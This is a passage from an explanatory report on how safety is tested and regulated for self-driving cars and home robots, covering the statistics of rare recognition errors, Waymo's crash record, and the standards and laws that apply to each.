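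Once the developer has a pair, it can build the scene in a 3D simulator, paste the object into a recording, or use an image generator to add it. As in any test for contextual misrecognition, each scene needs a matching control scene with the object in a usual place, and both scenes need versions with the object at several positions.

### Why it takes 3,000 encounters

Suppose a car fails to respond to a cow in a street in a fraction p of encounters, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a failure is

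(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs a test that a car with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

ISO 21448 contains nearly the same formula for distance. Betschinske and colleagues give it as

required distance = −ln(α) / acceptable rate,

where α is the accepted chance of passing a car that is too dangerous, here 0.05. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, a useful rule is that a developer needs three times as many clean encounters as the "one in" number it wants to claim.

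If the car fails even once in the 2,995 encounters, it doesn't pass the test. The developer could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but the test would then need about 4,744 encounters. The developer can't plan for 2,995 and extend the test after a failure, because the extra chances make a dangerous car more likely to pass eventually. Even a good car that fails only once in 10,000 encounters has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995.

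If a car meets a cow in a street once per million miles, 3,000 encounters take three billion miles. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the three months to June 2026, so at that pace they would need 15 years to drive three billion. Waymo's total of 271 million miles would include about 271 such encounters. If the cars had handled all of them correctly, Waymo could claim a failure rate below about 1.1%, but only if its software had stayed much the same throughout, which it hasn't.

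Developers can get round some of this by splitting the risk in two:

collisions per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter.

One encounter per million miles and one failure per 1,000 encounters give one collision per billion miles. The developer can measure the encounter rate on the road and the failure rate in simulation or on a track. Because either estimate could be wrong, the developer needs 97.5% confidence in each to have at least 95% confidence in their product, which raises the required number of failure-free encounters to about 3,700. The developer also needs an independent way to count cows in its recordings, because using the camera model that misses them would make the counts of both encounters and failures too low.

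In theory, redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed much more. If the camera model and the lidar check each miss 1 cow in 32, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same cow about 1 time in 1,000. Roughly 120 encounters without a miss would then be enough for each channel. Because this reduction depends on independence, the developer also needs evidence against common-cause failures, in which a single cause makes both channels miss the same cow.

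Finally, a developer could treat unusual objects as one group. If there are 1,000 pairs and the car meets each once per million miles, it meets one of them every 1,000 miles. A fleet the size of Waymo's would collect 3,000 encounters in less than a week. But each pair makes up only a thousandth of the total, so a car could fail every time it met a cow in a street and still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the group.

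### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence about deployed driverless cars is Waymo's crash record. In September 2026 the company updated its comparison with human drivers to cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports the main results, from which the approximate number of Waymo crashes follows:

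| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than expected | Implied Waymo crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | About 185 |
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | About 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 86 | 6 or 7 |
| Injury at an intersection | 96% | 390 | About 16 |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it sends to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and mileage from the areas where its cars operate, adjusted for location and road type. Waymo's rate is 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, compared with 2.34 for human drivers, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*.

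People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo also applies a 32% correction to the human figure. Even without it, Waymo would still have roughly 75% fewer injury crashes. Serious crashes are so few that chance affects their count more. If Waymo had 3, its long-run average for that distance could plausibly be as high as 9, which would still be about 85% below the expected 58.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In July 2026 it published a study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The study supports Waymo's result but doesn't verify it, since it covers less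 than a fifth as many miles. Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate. That figure is probably based on few miles, because Waymo didn't open its service to the public there until 2025.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This second comparison answers one of the more serious criticisms of Waymo's comparison, that average human traffic includes old cars without automatic emergency braking. But liability claims mostly reflect crashes for which Waymo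 had to pay, so they are weaker evidence about crashes that other drivers caused.

Other criticisms are harder to answer. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get almost no snow and that the comparison can't adjust for every difference, such as time of day. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, and Koopman objects that company dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures. None of these problems comes close to cancelling an 82% reduction, so the evidence is good that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on the city streets where they drive.

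Waymo's driving data are not yet sufficient to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Americans have about one road death per 80 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would have had only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. The rate on city streets may also differ from the national one.

### How a good average can hide a dangerous failure

Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars met a cow or something equally out of place once per million miles, hit it every time, and injured someone in one collision out of ten. Over 271 million miles, this would add about 27 injury crashes. If Waymo otherwise had 185, the total would be 212, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to about 79%. Readers of this overall figure would hardly notice that the cars had failed in every such encounter.

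Injury-crash figures leave out some dangerous behaviour. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so it would have omitted the taxis that drove into closed freeway lanes even if they had hit someone. They hit no one, and the figures don't count errors that injure nobody, on any road, or harm to pets.

Averages can also conceal who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. (The figure includes obstructions as well as collisions, and the district has many emergency calls.)

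One could argue that the average crash rate matters most, because if driverless cars cause 82% fewer injuries, keeping them off the road until they can recognise every cow would mean more people hurt in the meantime. That is a strong argument against banning the cars over one rare fault. But fixing the fault, or keeping the cars off the particular roads where it occurs, would also improve the average, so the argument is weak against either of those measures. A regulator needs the crash rate to judge overall safety and the list of known failures to identify specific faults.

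### What regulators require

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles. The federal safety standards consist mostly of tests for specific features of conventional cars, so a car can meet all of them without having to recognise anything unusual. After release, companies have to recall vehicles with safety defects and, since 2021, report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Koopman and Widen explain that NHTSA looks for patterns of failure and hasn't historically considered whether a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall, so Waymo could have a very good crash rate and still have to recall its cars repeatedly in 2026. But recalls come after the failures, and a context error that causes one unusual crash a year may never form a pattern.

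The newest rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers would need a safety case and a safety management system, which is an organised process for finding and handling risks.

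The regulation has not yet taken effect. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. They have until the end of January 2027 to object, and it enters into force if no more than a fifth of them do. The United States is not one of the participating countries. A parallel "global technical regulation" is open to it, but would have to become US law before it applied there. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists similar requirements in the parallel text, including tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomes the rules but cautions against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

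The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 has set approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. An approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety evidence, audits its safety management and has the vehicle tested before sale. The rules give one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible acceptance criterion. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show through driving alone that a vehicle meets this criterion. At an average of 20 mph, that is 600 million miles, more than twice Waymo's total. The authority therefore has to rely heavily on simulation and argument.

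The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. The Act makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. A careful driver would stop for a cow in a street, so the principle covers that case, but it doesn't specify how to test whether a vehicle would stop.

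None of these rules appears to specifically address context errors. The closest are the search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448, which is voluntary, and NHTSA's letter about emergency scenes, which concerns one group of hazards. The general duties in the UN, EU and UK rules could all cover a failure to recognise a cow in a street, but a manufacturer could write a long safety case without comparing how well its system recognises the same object in two places.

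A regulator could ask for that comparison. For example, it could require the manufacturer to report how often the car misses each of 50 objects in a usual and an unusual place, with the objects equally visible, and to explain any large difference between the two rates. It would have to keep some of the object-place pairs secret and change them regularly, or manufacturers could train their models on the list.

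## Which safety rules apply to home robots

Home robots get much less official scrutiny before sale than self-driving cars. No US agency approves them, and in the EU the maker can often assess its own product. Where the maker has obligations, the main one is to identify the robot's hazards and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The maker largely decides how much of this risk reduction depends on the robot recognising objects correctly.

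### The standards

Three standards come closest to covering a general-purpose home robot:

| Standard | Latest known status | Covers homes? | Tasks it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, personal care robots | 2014 edition current, revision in final draft (June 2026) | Yes | Uses that the maker defines |
| UL 3300, service and consumer robots | Current edition published in April 2025 | Yes, but the best-known certificates are for commercial robots | A product with a known function |
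| ISO 25785-1, robots that balance actively | Committee draft (June 2026) | No | Industrial uses that the maker defines |

ISO 13482 (ISO, 2014) fits home robots best. It covers "mobile servant robots", which move around and handle objects for people. The maker has to consider wrong decisions by the robot, uncertainty about the objects it handles, and sudden movements by people or pets. An analysis of a table-clearing robot should therefore include the risk that it mistakes bleach for lemonade, but the standard's list of hazards contains no test for that error.

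The 2014 edition can also protect pets. It defines the "safety-related objects" that a robot must not harm as people, domestic animals and property, with the kinds of animal depending on the robot's intended use. ISO 12100, the general risk-assessment standard for machinery, doesn't deal with harm to animals (ISO, 2010).

ISO 13482 describes detection mainly in terms of space. If a person or pet enters a "safeguarded space" around the robot, the robot has to respond, for example by slowing down. If they enter a "protective stop space", it has to stop. A distance sensor can do much of this detection without identifying what entered. But it isn't enough for a robot sorting washing, which has to distinguish the towels it should touch from a cat it shouldn't.

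Tests of detection may not cover recognition at all. For example, *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) notes that the standard for driverless industrial trucks uses two dark cylinders to represent a standing and a lying person. The paper also explains that safety engineers rate a safety function by how often it fails dangerously. Such a rating covers a broken sensor better than a working camera model that gives the wrong answer. *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (2016) suggests that, for farm robots, these ratings don't directly apply to the vision algorithm.

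Performance level d, a common rating for machinery, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a child's hand comes near a robot's gripper 10 times an hour, and the camera model misses it 1 time in 1,000. The model would then miss a hand once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the permitted failure rate, even with every component working.

Other guidance doesn't fill this gap. ISO's companion document on test methods lets makers choose their tests based on their own risk assessments. ISO (2021) gives advice on machine learning in machinery but leaves out AI in safety-related sensors and AI designed to act beyond specified limits.

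### A robot without a fixed list of tasks

Under ISO 13482, the maker is expected to define what the robot is for, but doesn't have to give a fixed list of tasks. ISO guidance (2019) mentions tidying up and preparing drinks as work that a robot might do alone, but describes robots' autonomy as still fairly low and often limited to simple decisions. The maker is responsible for those decisions and has to judge which ones the robot can make without unacceptable risk.

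That is much harder for a robot that takes orders in ordinary language. Under the guidance, anyone who alters a robot's software beyond the maker's stated limits has to carry out a new risk assessment. But an owner can give a general-purpose robot a new job with one sentence, without changing its software. Other rules could also apply to some jobs. For example, the guidance says a robot that both serves food and dispenses medicine to a patient should also meet medical device standards.

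ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the new edition of ISO 13482, applies to a robot with several uses if at least one intended use falls within its scope. It has separate clauses on sensing objects and on autonomous decisions. Its scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions pets, though later clauses could still cover them.

ISO registered the final draft of a new edition of ISO 13482 for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as unpublished in June 2026. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy review, already cites an "ISO 13482:2025" and says it emphasises checking decisions with several kinds of sensor. Such checks could help with context errors, but a maker can't yet claim to meet a published 2025 edition.

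The edition of UL 3300 described in UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) adds requirements for a product's robotic functions to existing standards for its other functions. This approach, from the US safety organisation UL, works well for a robot with one job. In March 2026 UL Solutions (2026) announced its first certification of a robot for public spaces, Simbe's Tally, which scans supermarket shelves. The evaluation included fire, electric shock and safe movement, according to IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot*. LG's restaurant serving robot had earned a UL 3300 certificate by 2022 (Robotics & Automation News, 2022). Neither certificate is evidence that a robot can distinguish hazardous items from safe ones, such as bleach from a drink.

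*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that two-legged robots can fall when they lose power, which undermines the usual assumption that cutting the power makes a machine safe. ISO 25785-1 addresses this problem, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* expressly excludes household use and hazards from dangerous loads such as acids. The committee hopes to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

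### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 despite the recent delay to parts of the AI Act, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). It replaces an older directive and requires makers to assess the risks, keep technical documents and declare that the machine meets the safety requirements. Those requirements cover domestic animals and property where appropriate.

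The regulation may not cover every home robot. It excludes household appliances already covered by EU laws on electrical or radio equipment, and a maker could argue that a housework robot is such an appliance. ISO's draft revision has an annex linking it to the regulation, which suggests that the drafters expect the regulation to cover at least some service robots. If the regulation doesn't cover a robot, the EU's general product safety rules still require the robot to be safe.

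The regulation requires an outside assessment when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function, such as stopping for a person. It is unclear whether this includes a model that stops learning before sale. A maker could also use a simple distance sensor for the safety function. This may well be better for avoiding collisions, but a camera model that confuses bleach with lemonade would then not need the outside assessment.

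The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems keep a machine within its defined task and movement space. A maker could define the task narrowly, as carrying plates, or broadly, as housework. The broad definition would give little protection because it would allow almost anything the owner might ask for.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. As passed in 2024, this category included AI that performs a safety function in certain products that need an outside assessment. Developers of such AI have to declare its accuracy and use data that reflect the setting where people will use it. For a home robot, that data might include images of cats in laundry baskets. Of the duties in these laws, this data requirement comes closest to addressing contextual misrecognition.

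A July 2026 law, which *ARC-2* (2026) cites as Regulation 2026/1744, amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The high-risk duties for AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. Makers need to read the amended laws together to see which duties apply directly to a robot.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, but this would help an injured family only if they first suspected that the robot had caused the harm.

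In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has no mandatory standard specifically for general-purpose home robots. Standards such as UL 3300 are voluntary, although a shop or insurer can require them. Makers must tell the CPSC within 24 hours if they get information suggesting a defect that could create a substantial hazard. This duty concerns risks to people, so an injury to a pet would matter mainly if it suggested that people could be hurt too.

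### What makers claim

Makers of home robots publish more about the robots' bodies than about how often the robots misrecognise things. In its launch material, 1X said that NEO weighs about 30 kg and has a soft body with tendon-driven joints. It also claimed that NEO can lift about 70 kg, so a light robot can still be strong. Journalists reported at the launch that NEO would not handle hot, heavy or sharp objects.

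1X's remote operators may recognise bleach more reliably than the model does, but they see only through the robot's cameras, so bleach in a drinks bottle could mislead them too. They also cannot help when the robot does chores on its own.

Figure says its Figure 03 robot has soft textiles and foam that reduce the risk of trapping a finger, and fingertip sensors that can detect a few grams of force. In November 2025, its former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure rejected the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Independent measurements would help settle how much force the robots can exert.

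In the summer of 2026, humanoid makers said they knew of no case in which a humanoid robot had seriously hurt or killed someone, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The same article mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Some humanoids also work away from people, including one that Agility keeps behind Plexiglas in a factory, so the makers' statement is weak evidence about safety in homes.

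Neura's founder told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This would reduce the risk to people nearby, but it is the company's description rather than a test result. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV tests provide measured results, but only for models. A finished robot could do better or worse depending on its sensors, hands and safeguards.

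### Can physical limits make recognition errors tolerable?

A robot that is too light, slow and soft to injure anyone can mistake a child for a cushion without doing much harm. These physical limits work whatever the camera model outputs, so an unusual scene can't make them fail. They are also easier to test than the model, because an engineer can measure the force of a closing hand in an afternoon but can't try every combination of object and room.

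Kinetic energy figures support this for collisions. A 30 kg robot moving at 0.25 metres per second has less than 1 joule of kinetic energy, compared with 15 joules at walking pace. A safe grip is harder to define, partly because one that is comfortable for an adult could hurt a toddler. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 notes that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed at the time, and suggests that future editions could include more data for children and elderly people.

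The main objection is that many household injuries need very little force from the robot:

- A hand that presses with 10 newtons over a square centimetre is harmless to most people. If the same force acts through one centimetre of a blade's edge that is a hundredth of a millimetre wide, the pressure is 1,000 times higher.
- Water at 60°C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, and fresh tea is hotter. A robot can spill it while moving slowly.
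- A tablet weighs less than a gram, but giving a child the wrong one can be fatal.
- If a 30 kg robot falls 2.5 metres down a staircase, it releases about 735 joules, nearly 50 times its energy at walking pace.

A maker could ban the robot from handling hot drinks, knives and medicines, and from using stairs. As with the hob, these bans work best if they don't rely on the camera model. A heat sensor in the robot's hand can detect a hot mug, the family can lock away medicines, and a physical gate can keep the robot off the stairs.

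Physical limits therefore make many contact errors tolerable, such as brushing against a person the robot didn't recognise. They don't make errors such as mistaking bleach for lemonade tolerable. A maker that relies on these limits should list the objects and places that could still cause serious harm, then test the separate safeguard for each one.

### How the evidence compares with that for cars

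The rules for self-driving cars are incomplete too, but they demand more evidence than those for home robots:

| | Self-driving cars | Home robots |
|---|---|---|
| Check before sale | An authority assesses fully automated vehicles in the EU, while US carmakers certify their own | The maker often assesses its own robot in the EU, and no US agency approves it |
| Recognition errors when nothing has broken | ISO 21448 sets out a detailed process | ISO 13482 requires makers to consider wrong decisions |
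| Reports after release | US companies must report specified crashes | US makers must report substantial product hazards, with no robot-specific system |
| Public record of use | 271 million driverless miles for Waymo | Nothing comparable |

It is reasonable to require more evidence for cars overall than for home robots, because a car can kill at ordinary speeds, but that is a weaker reason to require so little evidence for a robot that handles knives and hot oil.

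Home robots could build a useful safety record fairly quickly. If 10,000 robots each worked four hours a day, they would accumulate 14.6 million hours a year. They would then need about two years without a death to meet the EU's example criterion for automated vehicles, not counting hours under remote control.
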